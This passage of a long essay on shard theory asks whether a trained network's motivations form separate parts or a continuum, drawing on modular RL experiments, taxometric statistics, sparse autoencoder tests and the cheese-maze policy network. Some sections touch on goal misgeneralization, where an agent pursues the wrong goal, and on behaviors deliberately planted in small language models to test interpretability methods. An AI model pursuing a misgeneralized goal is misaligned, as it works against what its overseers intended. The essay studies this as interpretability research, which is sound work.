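Turner thought shards would reject any utility function if they foresaw absurd results, such as half the universe filled with tiny patterns that technically count as dogs. Dai replied that the shards might not be clever enough to spot a bad utility function, that competition might force an AI to adopt one before it was ready, and that a function acceptable to an AI's shards might not be safe for people. Dai's first objection is hard to dismiss because Pope and Turner estimated that most shards optimize about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does. Such shards can't foresee a utility function's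 results unless the planner does the bargaining for them.

Making the parts more intelligent might not fix this. *Selection processes for subagents* considers what would happen if someone made all of a brain's hypothetical subagents smarter and better at communicating. They might reach agreements like insurance contracts, which settle in advance what happens in every possible state of the world. The post expresses doubt that the result would reliably pursue what people would want on full reflection. An agreement could be stable among the subagents even if it represented the person's values poorly.

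Pope's account of moral philosophy requires shards to do less. Someone with ordinary views about stealing and killing has to choose a charity, finds that those views don't help, and adopts utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should produce as much well-being as possible. But some of its implications for stealing and killing conflict with the person's old views. The person looks for these conflicts, then modifies utilitarianism, restricts it to questions like charity, or gives it up. Pope called this a negotiation, but it is closer to checking a proposed rule against a list of examples, which a person can do without separate parties inside them.

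### Sotala and Ainslie

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of LessWrong posts on subagents, said in the comments on Chan's critique (posted as LawrenceC) that his own model was close to shard theory. In his model, subagents submit competing bids, and a selection mechanism picks the winner based partly on reinforcement learning and partly on which subagents have made successful predictions before. This resembles the rule in which the stronger shard takes control, except that a strong bid from a subagent with a poor record can lose.

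Sotala also described how something that looks like a subagent with a purpose can arise from simple learning. If a person's anger often causes harm, learning may reinforce any mental rule that blocks the anger, such as one that produces confusion instead. The rule only has to activate when anger starts, but in time the person can seem to have a confused part that wants to keep the angry part quiet. Chan objected that "subagent" suggests more goal-directedness than a habit has. Sotala replied that he had drifted towards more general words such as "subsystems" and "parts" for this reason.

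Bargaining matters more in the work of the psychiatrist George Ainslie, whom shard theorists have cited on addiction. The parties in Ainslie's account are a person's interests at different times. He argued that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, which means that a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$ has the value

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Take a drinker for whom a drink is worth 6 in the evening and a clear head is worth 10 the next morning, with $D$ in days and $k=1$. Three days ahead, the drink is worth 1.5 and the clear head 2, so the drinker plans to stay sober. On the evening itself the drink is worth 6 and the clear head 5, so the drinker drinks.

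Ainslie's remedy is to treat tonight's choice as a precedent. If drinking tonight also means drinking on the next three nights, the four drinks are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 this evening, and the four clear mornings are worth about 12.8. Staying sober is then worth more, as long as the drinker believes that tonight's choice will affect the later ones. The drinker tonight is in effect cooperating with the drinker on later nights, and one lapse can destroy the trust between them.

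All of this happens in a system with one discount curve and one way of valuing drinks, and it doesn't require separate machinery for drinking and sobriety. So even good evidence that people bargain with themselves wouldn't be evidence that their motivations have separate parts, because the bargaining parties can be the same person at different moments of choice.

### From shards to a rational agent

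Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, complained that shard theory's supporters were so determined to reject the idea of a rational utility maximizer that they ignored a more interesting question: "how do rational agents emerge from collections of shards?" He wanted the theory to describe a spectrum in which simple rules combine into subagents, which then combine into more goal-directed ones. For example, an ordinary concern for other people's welfare might develop into a utilitarian subagent that weighs every consequence.

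Another commenter argued that shard theory starts with rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another. In the commenter's view, the hard part of understanding advanced AI had always been how a collection of crude rules turns into a rational agent. If the theory doesn't explain how a shard becomes one, it has only moved the problem inside the agent.

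Turner denied ignoring the question, and pointed to his work on the diamond problem and his exchange with Dai. But he agreed there was a substantial gap. He said he had been writing pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for how a shard-based agent might plan while reflecting on itself. He had burned out before getting past the introductory material and turned to experiments, partly because he hadn't yet confirmed that real networks develop several situation-dependent shards.

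Ngo also argued that the theory mostly restates a common assumption, that networks are sets of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Turner answered that people who say this usually imagine many shallow statistical rules, whereas he meant rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. That is a real difference, but it makes it more important to explain how the rules interlock. Adding logits might be enough to explain how a baby chooses between two rooms, but it doesn't explain how the baby comes to compare them.

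### One learner per need

Researchers can also build separate parts into a learner and test how well they work together. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated animal four needs, comparable to food and water. They compared a learner with one network for each need to a learner with a single network for all four.

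The animal lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner. It sensed the resources in its own square and the eight around it, as well as four internal levels, one for each need. Each level began at 0.5, below its target of 5. It fell by 0.004 with every step and rose when the animal moved to a square with the matching resource. Staying in one corner would satisfy one need while the other levels fell. Each learner had one continuous run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its supplies were running down.

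Both learners used Q-learning, in which a network predicts how much future reward each possible move will bring. The single network received one reward for reducing its overall shortfall. In the modular learner, each network received a reward only for its own need. The learner then added the four predictions for each possible move and made the move with the highest total. Both learners had about 1.09 million adjustable weights. The researchers chose the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, to suit the single network and used it for both.

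The modular learner needed almost no deliberate exploration. The single network did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start, but the modular learner matched or beat the best single networks while making only about 1 percent of its moves at random throughout. The researchers attribute this to each module exploring when another module determines the action. For example, if thirst leads the animal to the water, the food module learns about a corner it would not have chosen.

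In another experiment, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value the learners had never met, halfway through the run. The single network lost control of the other three levels and showed no clear recovery, while the modular learner kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later study from the same project, found similar advantages in various environments. Its modular learners also coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. The study suggests that such advantages may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

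Some of the modules' advantage in the 2022 experiments could have come from the rewards, which differed slightly between the two learners. If the shortfalls are $d_1$ to $d_4$, the single network earned reward by reducing $\sqrt{\sum d_i^4}$, while the modules together earned reward by reducing $\sum d_i^2$. A shortfall of 4 in one resource gives 16 by either formula. A shortfall of 2 in all four gives 8 by the single network's formula and 16 by the modules'. The researchers scored performance by the sum of the shortfalls, which is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. So the single network earned more reward for reaching the state with the worse score, while the modules together earned the same for reaching either. By the end of training, the single network could still reliably do the basic task of reaching a range of targets.

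The learner described in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, selects an action by adding up its modules' predictions, which is the first of the three rules for juice and company. The review describes the modules as competing, but strictly no module wins. Adding predictions can mislead the learner. Suppose rewards one move away count for half, and a square has food worth 10 just to its left and water worth 10 just to its right. The food module values the square at 5, which assumes the animal will go left, and the water module values it at 5, which assumes the animal will go right. The total of 10 beats the 8 for a neighboring square that offers 4 of each immediately. But the animal can go only one way next, so the first square is worth only about 5.

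These experiments are a good reason to build agents with separate parts when their needs conflict. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training, which optimizes a single number, produces such parts, because the researchers built in the modules and gave each its own reward. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) also compared built-in modules with a single network, on a task where an agent had to avoid a predator while pursuing other objectives. The modular controller, which learned how to arbitrate between its modules, did better on average in studies of three and six training runs. The paper also suggests penalties and rewards to make the modules specialize more, so building in separate modules may not be enough to give each its own job.

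Modules can also be useful without being separate motivations. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* trained agents to navigate with incomplete information and found that they did better with separate, specialized modules for estimating the situation and choosing movements. Both jobs help the agent reach whatever goal it has. If modules help for reasons like this, a network might divide its work among them and still have a single motivation.

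*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* describes one way that parts could emerge without anyone building them in. The system is a 2-by-2 matrix that turns two inputs into two outputs. If its only goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), any matrix whose rows each sum to 1 will do, including one in which both outputs depend equally on both inputs. A second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The only matrix that achieves both is

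$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which each output depends on its own input alone. When the environment switches back and forth between the goals, the matrix evolves towards this modular form.

Something similar could happen to a baby whose rewards for juice and for company vary separately, but not to one who always gets them together. In the model, however, the only way to satisfy both goals is modular. A large network usually has many ways to satisfy all its training goals, and most of those ways may mix the goals together.

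### Interaction without separate parties

On the continuous picture, no separate shards exist to submit bids. Bids that add up survive this change easily. Let $f(x)$ be the density of active computations at point $x$ in the space of computations, and let $b(x,o)$ be how strongly a computation there pushes for option $o$. The logit for that option is then

$$L(o) = \int f(x)\,b(x,o)\,dx.$$

The juice-shard's bid is an investigator's name for the part of this total that comes from one region. Moving the region's border changes the bid but doesn't affect the baby's choice.

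The other rules depend on where the borders between shards are. Suppose one investigator counts a single juice-shard with a bid of 2, and another counts four juice subshards with bids of 0.5 each. If the bids add up, both predict juice with a probability of 0.73. If the strongest bid takes control, the first investigator predicts 0.88, but the second predicts 0.27, because the friend-shard's bid of 1 is now the strongest. If the shards' policies are mixed evenly, the first predicts 0.57 and the second 0.55. So anyone who holds that the strongest shard wins must also hold that something other than the investigator's choice determines where one shard ends.

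Computations can still affect one another on the continuous picture, but the interactions are between places in the space. For example, activity around thirst might weaken the effects of nearby computations to do with company more than those of distant ones. An investigator could describe this with a function $K(x,y)$ for how much activity at $x$ changes the effect of activity at $y$. This is the continuous counterpart of the interaction term for pairs of components. If $K$ is zero everywhere, the contributions add. If it is large and negative between two regions, activity in one suppresses the effect of activity in the other, and the baby will behave much as if the stronger of two shards had taken control.

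The counterpart to agentic shards gaining control would be a gradual shift of the distribution towards computations that activate in most contexts and steer the agent away from situations that would activate others. This could happen without any particular shard gaining control.

Bargaining is harder to translate because the outcome can depend on the number of parties. In the example with dogs and diamonds, Nash's rule gave 5.5 carats and 2.5 hours. If the agent had one dog-shard and four diamond-shards, each a full party, the rule would maximize $(c-5)^4(d-2)$ and give 5.8 carats and 2.2 hours. A continuum has no fixed number of parties, so the rule gives no definite answer unless someone assigns weights to its regions. This problem doesn't arise for Ainslie's drinker, because each evening's choice counts as one party however the drinker's computations are arranged.

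## What evidence could tell parts from a continuum

A baby can hesitate between juice and a friend, settle on a compromise or seem to bargain with itself whether or not its motivations have separate parts, so this behavior can't distinguish the two pictures. They do predict different results for some experiments. The most informative of these look at intermediate cases, because the pictures differ mostly in how much lies between the dense regions.

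Most of these experiments are practical only on artificial networks, because researchers can't switch off circuits in a baby's brain or raise the same baby many times. Suppose engineers reward a network for fetching drinks, then offer it a series of five: apple juice, a smoothie, a yogurt drink, a milkshake and plain milk. If its motivations have separate parts, one circuit might make it fetch the first three drinks and another the last two. If they form a continuum, the computations behind fetching change gradually from juice to milk.

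| Test | Separate parts predict | A continuum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the drink gradually from juice to milk | One circuit's activity fades as the other's grows | New computations take over at each step, some of them most active for the drinks in between |
| Silence the computations that matter most for juice | Fetching drops for the first three drinks and hardly changes for the others | Fetching drops less and less along the series |
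| Retrain the network to stop fetching juice | The change spreads to the next two drinks and stops there | The change fades gradually along the series |
| Train many networks from different random starts | The same circuits recur, with the border in the same place | The dense regions vary in position and shape |
| Track each ability through training | Drinks that share a circuit improve together | Improvement spreads from each drink to its neighbors |

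Testing the drinks in the middle matters because separate parts and a continuum can produce the same results at the ends. Suppose retraining lowers the rate of fetching juice by 60 percentage points and milk by 2. The drops along the series might be 60, 58, 55, 4 and 2 points if there are separate parts, or 60, 46, 31, 17 and 2 if there is a continuum. Someone who tested only juice and milk would get the same two numbers either way, and might wrongly take the lack of spillover as evidence of separate circuits.

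Either result could come from perception rather than motivation. The network's visual layers might sort drinks into clear and milky ones, which would put a sharp step in the series even if the motivations behind fetching were continuous. Or some units might respond most to the yogurt drink because they recognize it, even though only two circuits act on what the network recognizes. Engineers can check for this by also training the network to name the drinks. If the same step or the same units appear during naming, the cause is probably perception.

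One version of the parts picture makes a stricter prediction about silencing. If active shards run independently and their bids add up, as in one of the claims that *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* lists, silencing the milk circuit should leave the juice circuit's contribution unchanged. A change would show that this version is wrong, but no change would fit both pictures, since the continuous picture is equally compatible with bids that add up.

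*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies the random-start test to how English forms questions. Turning "the dog that can swim will run" into a question means moving "will", the main auxiliary verb, to the front. A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "can the dog that swim will run?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, while other sentences favored one rule or the other. For each setup, the researchers trained 80 small language models that differed only in their random seed. When 10 percent of these other sentences favored the correct rule, some models scored 0 on test sentences that distinguished the rules, and others scored 80 to 100 percent. When 90 percent favored it, most six-layer models scored 100 percent and a few scored 0, but three-layer models formed a single group around 70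 percent.

These clusters show that training can end in one of a few distinct outcomes, but not that any one model contains separate parts, because a model that has learned a rule may carry it out with one undivided system. A lack of clusters wouldn't rule out parts either, since networks with separate juice and milk circuits would form no clusters if the circuits' strengths varied smoothly from run to run. Random starts are more informative when investigators look inside the networks to check whether the border between circuits falls between the same two drinks each time.

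### Why behavior misleads

It would be much easier to watch what the network fetches than to record its circuits, but the shape of a choice curve reveals little about the machinery behind it. Suppose the probability of choosing juice over milk depends on some feature of the context $x$, such as how hot the day is, according to

$$P(\text{juice}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx}},$$

where $k$ sets how steep the response is. The probability climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about $4.4/k$. With $k=1$ the change takes 4.4 units and looks gradual. With $k=20$ it takes 0.22 units, so an experimenter who raises $x$ one unit at a time will see a sudden switch. The mechanism is the same smooth function in both cases. Smaller steps would reveal that the curve is steep rather than broken, but not whether one system or two produced it.

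Averaging has the opposite effect and can make abrupt switches look gradual. Suppose a network has 100 circuits that each push it towards juice when on, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees of warming. At 3 degrees 30 circuits are on, and at 7 degrees 70 are on, so their combined push rises in almost a straight line. Pooling data from many networks has the same effect. If each of 100 networks switches abruptly from milk to juice, but at its own temperature, the average across networks rises smoothly.

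Investigators therefore need to look at several choices within each episode, because a single choice is always either juice or milk and provides too little evidence.

### Ten choices in an episode

Suppose an agent makes ten choices between A and B in every episode, and over many episodes it picks A half the time. One explanation is that each choice is independent, with A and B equally likely. Another is that one of two goals governs each episode, and the agent picks A with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other. The average count of A is five per episode under both explanations, but the count varies much more between episodes under the second.

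For independent choices, the variance of the count is

$$10 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 2.5.$$

With two goals, the variance among episodes governed by the same goal is $10 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. The goals' averages, nine and one, are each four away from the overall average of five, which adds $4^2 = 16$ for a total variance of 16.9.

The difference is easy to detect, because with thirty episodes an estimate of the smaller variance would typically be off by only about 0.6. Independent choices also produce exactly five As in about 25 percent of episodes, whereas the agent with two goals picks A exactly five times in about one episode in 670. It picks A at least eight times or at most twice in 93 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for independent choices.

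A large variance shows that choices within an episode go together, but two goals are only one possible reason. If the probability of picking A is $p$ in a given episode and varies from episode to episode, the variance of the count is

$$10\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) + 90\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$. An agent whose $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 10, with no distinct goals at all. For this agent every count from zero to ten is equally common, while two goals produce two humps with a gap between them. So the shape of the distribution matters as well as its variance. Location can also tie choices together. If the agent fetches A and is then standing next to more of A, it may pick A again simply because A is closer, so the experimenter should return it to the same starting place after each choice.

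This test detects switching, so it misses parts that influence every choice together. If one shard always adds 1 to the logit for A and another always adds 1 to the logit for B, the softmax function makes A and B equally likely on each choice, and the variance is 2.5. An agent with no parts and no preference would have the same variance. Conversely, an undivided network could produce a variance of 16.9 by switching between two modes. The test is for discrete behavior, and as with Pope's automaton, the result leaves open whether the components are discrete.

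### Categories and dimensions

Psychologists have a similar problem when they ask whether a condition is a distinct category or the far end of a range that includes everyone. The American psychologist Paul Meehl developed a family of methods for this called taxometric analysis. These methods examine how several measurements relate to one another, instead of looking for two humps in the distribution of a single measurement.

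The same reasoning works for a network's episodes. Suppose an investigator records three indicators in each episode: how fast the network heads for juice, how rarely it turns towards milk, and how active its juice detector is. There are two kinds of episode, and all three indicators average 2 units higher in juice episodes than in milk episodes. Within each kind they vary independently. The investigator sorts the episodes by speed, cuts the list into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two indicators within each slice. If a fraction $q$ of a slice consists of juice episodes, the covariance is

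$$q(1-q) \times 2 \times 2.$$

The covariance is 0.19 in a slice with 5 percent juice episodes, 1 in a slice with 50 percent, and 0.19 again at 95 percent. It peaks in the middle because the indicators covary only when a slice mixes the two kinds of episode, and the middle slice mixes them most evenly. If a single continuous quantity such as thirst drove all three indicators, no slice would mix two kinds of episode, and in the simplest case the covariance would be the same in every slice. This procedure is called MAXCOV, and *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* describes it alongside three others.

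Another method, MAMBAC, sorts cases by one indicator and moves a cut along the list, comparing the average of a second indicator above and below the cut. If there are two real categories, the difference is greatest where the cut best separates them. According to *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, the curve of these differences peaks when the construct is categorical and is bowl-shaped when it is dimensional.

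Real curves are seldom so clear, so researchers compare them with simulated ones. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, a 2025 study, explains the usual index. The researchers simulate one categorical and one dimensional population that match the real data in other respects, and measure how far the real curve is from each simulated curve. The index is

$$\text{CCFI} = \frac{\text{distance from dimensional curve}}{\text{distance from dimensional curve} + \text{distance from categorical curve}}.$$

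Distances of 0.03 and 0.01 give an index of 0.75, which favors a category. An index below 0.5 favors a dimension, but researchers treat values between 0.4 and 0.6 as ambiguous.

The procedures can give different answers for the same data. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential*, a study of how people answer questions about their childhood, reports indices of 0.12, 0.45 and 0.31 from three procedures. All three are on the dimensional side, but 0.45 is close to even. Skewed measurements can also cause errors, because a skewed dimension can produce a curve that rises at one end as if there were a small category there. The simulated populations therefore have to be as skewed as the real one. The indicators may also be related within a category for other reasons. For example, a network that moves fast in every episode will tend to have several high scores at once,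 which can blur the peak.

A more direct approach is to fit a mixture model and a factor model to the data and see which predicts it better, with a penalty for extra parameters. The mixture model assigns each episode to one of a few groups, each with its own averages for the indicators. The factor model places each episode on one or more continuous scales, and the indicators rise or fall with its position.

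These models are harder to tell apart than they seem. Suppose two equally common groups have averages that differ by 2 on every indicator, and within each group the indicators are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Each indicator then has a total variance of 2, and every pair has a covariance of 1. A factor model with one continuous scale of variance 1, plus independent noise of variance 1 on each indicator, gives the same variances and covariances, so an investigator who looks only at those can't distinguish the two models. The models differ only in whether the hidden score takes two values or a whole range, so the evidence has to come from the shape of the distribution.

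Combining several indicators makes that shape easier to see. In this example, each indicator on its own has a single hump, because the group averages are only two standard deviations apart. When three indicators are added up, the group averages of the total are 6 apart, and its standard deviation within each group is about 1.7. The distribution of the total therefore has two humps, and its height midway between them is less than half that of the peaks.

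Both models can also mislead. A mixture model can fit any skewed or flat distribution by adding groups, so it may find three kinds of episode where there is only one skewed continuum, and it may find a fourth with more data. A factor model can represent two real groups as one scale, especially if the investigator assumes without checking that positions on the scale are normally distributed.

For shards, the result also depends on what the investigator counts as a case. If each case is an episode, evidence for two categories shows that the network switches between modes. To learn about components, the investigator would have to treat each computation as a case and use its effects on fetching the five drinks as indicators. Finding two categories would then mean that most computations promote either juice-like or milk-like drinks, with few in between.

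### Jumps in training curves

Another problem with tracking abilities through training is that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a robot has to complete five steps to put away a piece of trash, and gets each step right independently with probability $p$, so it finishes the job with probability $p^5$. As training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the share of finished jobs rises from 3 to 8, 17, 33 and 59 percent, while the average number of mistakes falls steadily from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. An engineer who records only finished jobs might conclude that a tidying shard formed late in training, even though every step had been improving at a constant rate.

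Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to question reports that language models suddenly acquire abilities once they are large enough. They tested GPT-3 models of various sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The share of perfect answers rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits, but a measure that gave partial credit improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled as sudden were measured with one of two all-or-nothing metrics. These results compare models of different sizes rather than stages of training, but the same reasoning applies to both.

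Some jumps remain under a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions starts to improve only after the model's general prediction error falls below a certain level, and that the same turning point appears with two continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output. Zhao and colleagues also found that their clusters of runs remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. In some cases the continuous measure revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, so a crude metric can hide discreteness as well as create the appearance of it.

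Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained many small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of runs that succeeded rose gradually over most of the range. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough, and its timing would depend partly on luck.

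A smooth curve can also be made up of many small jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to work out whether three particular bits in a string added up to an odd or an even number. The error on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. Because the drops came at different times, the average error fell smoothly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that language models may likewise acquire knowledge and skills in indivisible units, which they call quanta.

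Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is more ambiguous. The prediction error for a few words dropped at one particular model size, but for most words it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting those words depends on many quanta, but a continuous improvement would look much the same, so their hypothesis is hard to test without an independent way to identify a quantum. Quanta are also skills rather than motivations, and a motivation could build up gradually even in a network that learned all its skills abruptly.

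For the series of drinks, it is more useful to ask whether different abilities improve together than whether any improves suddenly. If fetching juice, smoothies and yogurt drinks all improve at one time, and fetching milkshakes and milk at another, a shared circuit is a plausible explanation with almost any metric. But the engineers would have to offer all five drinks equally often. Michaud and colleagues found that networks learned subtasks roughly in order of how common they were, so some skills could otherwise improve together just because their drinks came up equally often.

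### Networks whose structure is known

All these methods can fail, so it makes sense to test them on systems where the answer is already known. Researchers have done this most often with sparse autoencoders, whose components are supposed to match a network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The autoencoders had the right number of components and were supposed to use the right number at a time. Three common types accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one setting. So a set of components can summarize a network's activity fairly well without matching its features.

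This was an easy case in some respects, because the features really were discrete. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, whose features also overlap and form hierarchies. They treat it as a minimum standard, since an autoencoder that fails on data made of separate features is unlikely to succeed on a real language model.

The opposite check is whether a method finds separate parts in something continuous. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gave autoencoders data that lay on a circle, which has no natural divisions. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 components divided the circle into 4, 8 and 24 arcs. Someone who saw only the list of 24 components could easily mistake one continuous quantity for 24 separate ones.

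*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) may offer a way to recognize this mistake. It mixed several known continuous shapes together and trained autoencoders on the result. An autoencoder either captured a shape with a compact set of components or scattered it across unrelated ones, depending on how many components it could use at once. The paper then modeled which components tended to be active together, and they fell into groups that matched the original shapes, even in some cases where the autoencoder had not captured a shape compactly. For a network with a juice-to-milk continuum, this suggests looking at how components relate to one another before counting them. But components may also be active together because the things they stand for often occur together, like juice and a grandmother.

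Goals are harder to recover than features. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network to predict the behavior of agents that pursued known subgoals in a grid world. A simple classifier reading the network's activations identified the current subgoal about 30 percent of the time in the early layers and about 50 percent from the middle layers onward. The subgoals were discrete by design, so a classifier that is wrong half the time isn't good evidence that the network lacks separate goals.

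Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, got an even more negative result. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different weights can serve the same goal. This conclusion seems too strong, because the tasks only involved sorting points into two groups, which is a very minimal kind of goal, and the classifier never saw the networks process an input. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. The experiment is a good reason not to look for motivations in raw weights, but it provides little evidence about activations or the effects of silencing circuits.

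Results can also depend on how engineers produce the test networks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven techniques to plant unusual behaviors in 61 small language models. Whether interpretability methods could find a behavior depended heavily on the technique, and behaviors planted by more realistic training were often harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend also checking that such models keep their general abilities and that their outputs and activations stay natural. Without these checks, a method that finds parts in artificially modified networks might be detecting traces of the modification.

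The strongest design would apply these precautions to motivations. Engineers would train one set of networks with separate rewards for juice and milk, which would appear independently of each other, with no intermediate drinks. They would train a second set on the full range of drinks from juice to milk, with a reward that varies smoothly across the range. Both sets would have the same architecture, amount of training and average reward. Investigators who didn't know which network came from which set would then apply each method and report whether it found parts. No study of exactly this kind appears to have been published.

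Separate rewards might still produce overlapping circuits, so the engineers should also build some networks by hand. Some would contain two separately trained circuits whose outputs are added together, and others would contain many small overlapping circuits, each tuned to a slightly different drink. A method would have to classify these networks correctly before anyone used it to determine what ordinary training produces.

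A method's error rates determine how strongly a positive result supports the existence of parts. Suppose a method gives a positive result for 90 percent of the networks that have parts, but also for 60 percent of the continuous ones. An investigator who initially considers parts and a continuum equally likely should raise the probability of parts only from 50 to 60 percent after a positive result. If the method gave a positive result for just 10 percent of the continuous networks, the investigator should raise it to 90 percent.

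## Evidence from a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for separate goals inside a network trained with ordinary reward and no built-in division into parts. Chan had asked for this kind of test on a small trained agent. Turner supervised the work and has since cited it as evidence that real networks develop several shards that depend on the situation.

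Di Langosco and colleagues had already trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They were studying goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image for learned patterns. At each step it receives a picture of a maze containing a mouse and a piece of cheese, and it outputs probabilities for moving the mouse in each of four directions or keeping it still. It has no memory of earlier steps.

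The network's only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. It trained for 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. Every reward therefore involved both cheese and the corner. Under Pope and Turner's definition, which counts shards by similar reinforcement events, this network should arguably have only one. But the researchers expected at least two, one for cheese and one for the corner, because they were counting by target.

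### Cheese or corner

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In a few mazes it went to neither. The mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

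The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training corner, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances was right 82.4 percent of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right square, fewer steps from the decision square, and closer to the decision square in a straight line.

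Distance from the corner mattered most, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9 percent. An earlier LessWrong post on the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), compared two mazes. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but wouldn't go even two for cheese farther from the corner in the other.

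The straight-line distance was more important to the theory because Turner had used shard theory to predict that visual closeness would matter too. The mouse has to follow the corridors, so an agent that cared only about getting reward quickly would count steps. The evidence for Turner's prediction is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent, or by about seven mazes in a test set of a thousand. The team also checked 13 networks that differed in the size of the training corner. Greater straight-line distance made cheese-seeking less likely in nine, made no difference in three, and made it more likely in one. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13.

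It is also unclear whether the alternative to cheese was a single corner goal. The regression predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese, not where it goes otherwise. If the corner attracted the mouse more strongly from nearby, as the cheese does, the distance from the decision square to the corner should help predict the choice. By itself it didn't help at all. Turner and colleagues at first found that it helped in combination with other distances, but the direction of its effect depended on which ones they included, so they dropped it. They also admitted that they had written off odd behavior as exceptions because they expected two goals. They still thought the network had some kind of corner goal, but concluded that its goals were richer than a combination of a cheese goal and a corner goal.

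Pooling results from thousands of mazes could hide sharp switches between going to the cheese and going to the corner, so the dependence on distance doesn't establish the continuous picture. To learn about components, the team had to examine the network's internals.

### Eleven maps of the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works like a rough map of the maze. The team inspected these maps by eye and found 11 in which the positive activations moved whenever the cheese did. Channel 55 was one of the clearest examples.

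To test what these channels do, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 maps with maps recorded in another maze. If the maps affect behavior only through the cheese's location, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, the replacements changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places.

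In a control on 30 mazes, the team measured the average change in action probabilities over all squares. For the 11 cheese channels, the change was 1.26 percent when the cheese's location in the other maze was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels. But more than two thirds of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so they also carry other information that affects the mouse's movements. Turner found the result weaker than he would have expected, though an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

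The team could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55, corresponding to a spot in the maze, to a high value. The mouse often went to that spot and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for spots near the route to the top right. Turner's rough guess was that, in the largest mazes, such edits send the mouse to the top-left corner about half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14 percent of the time.

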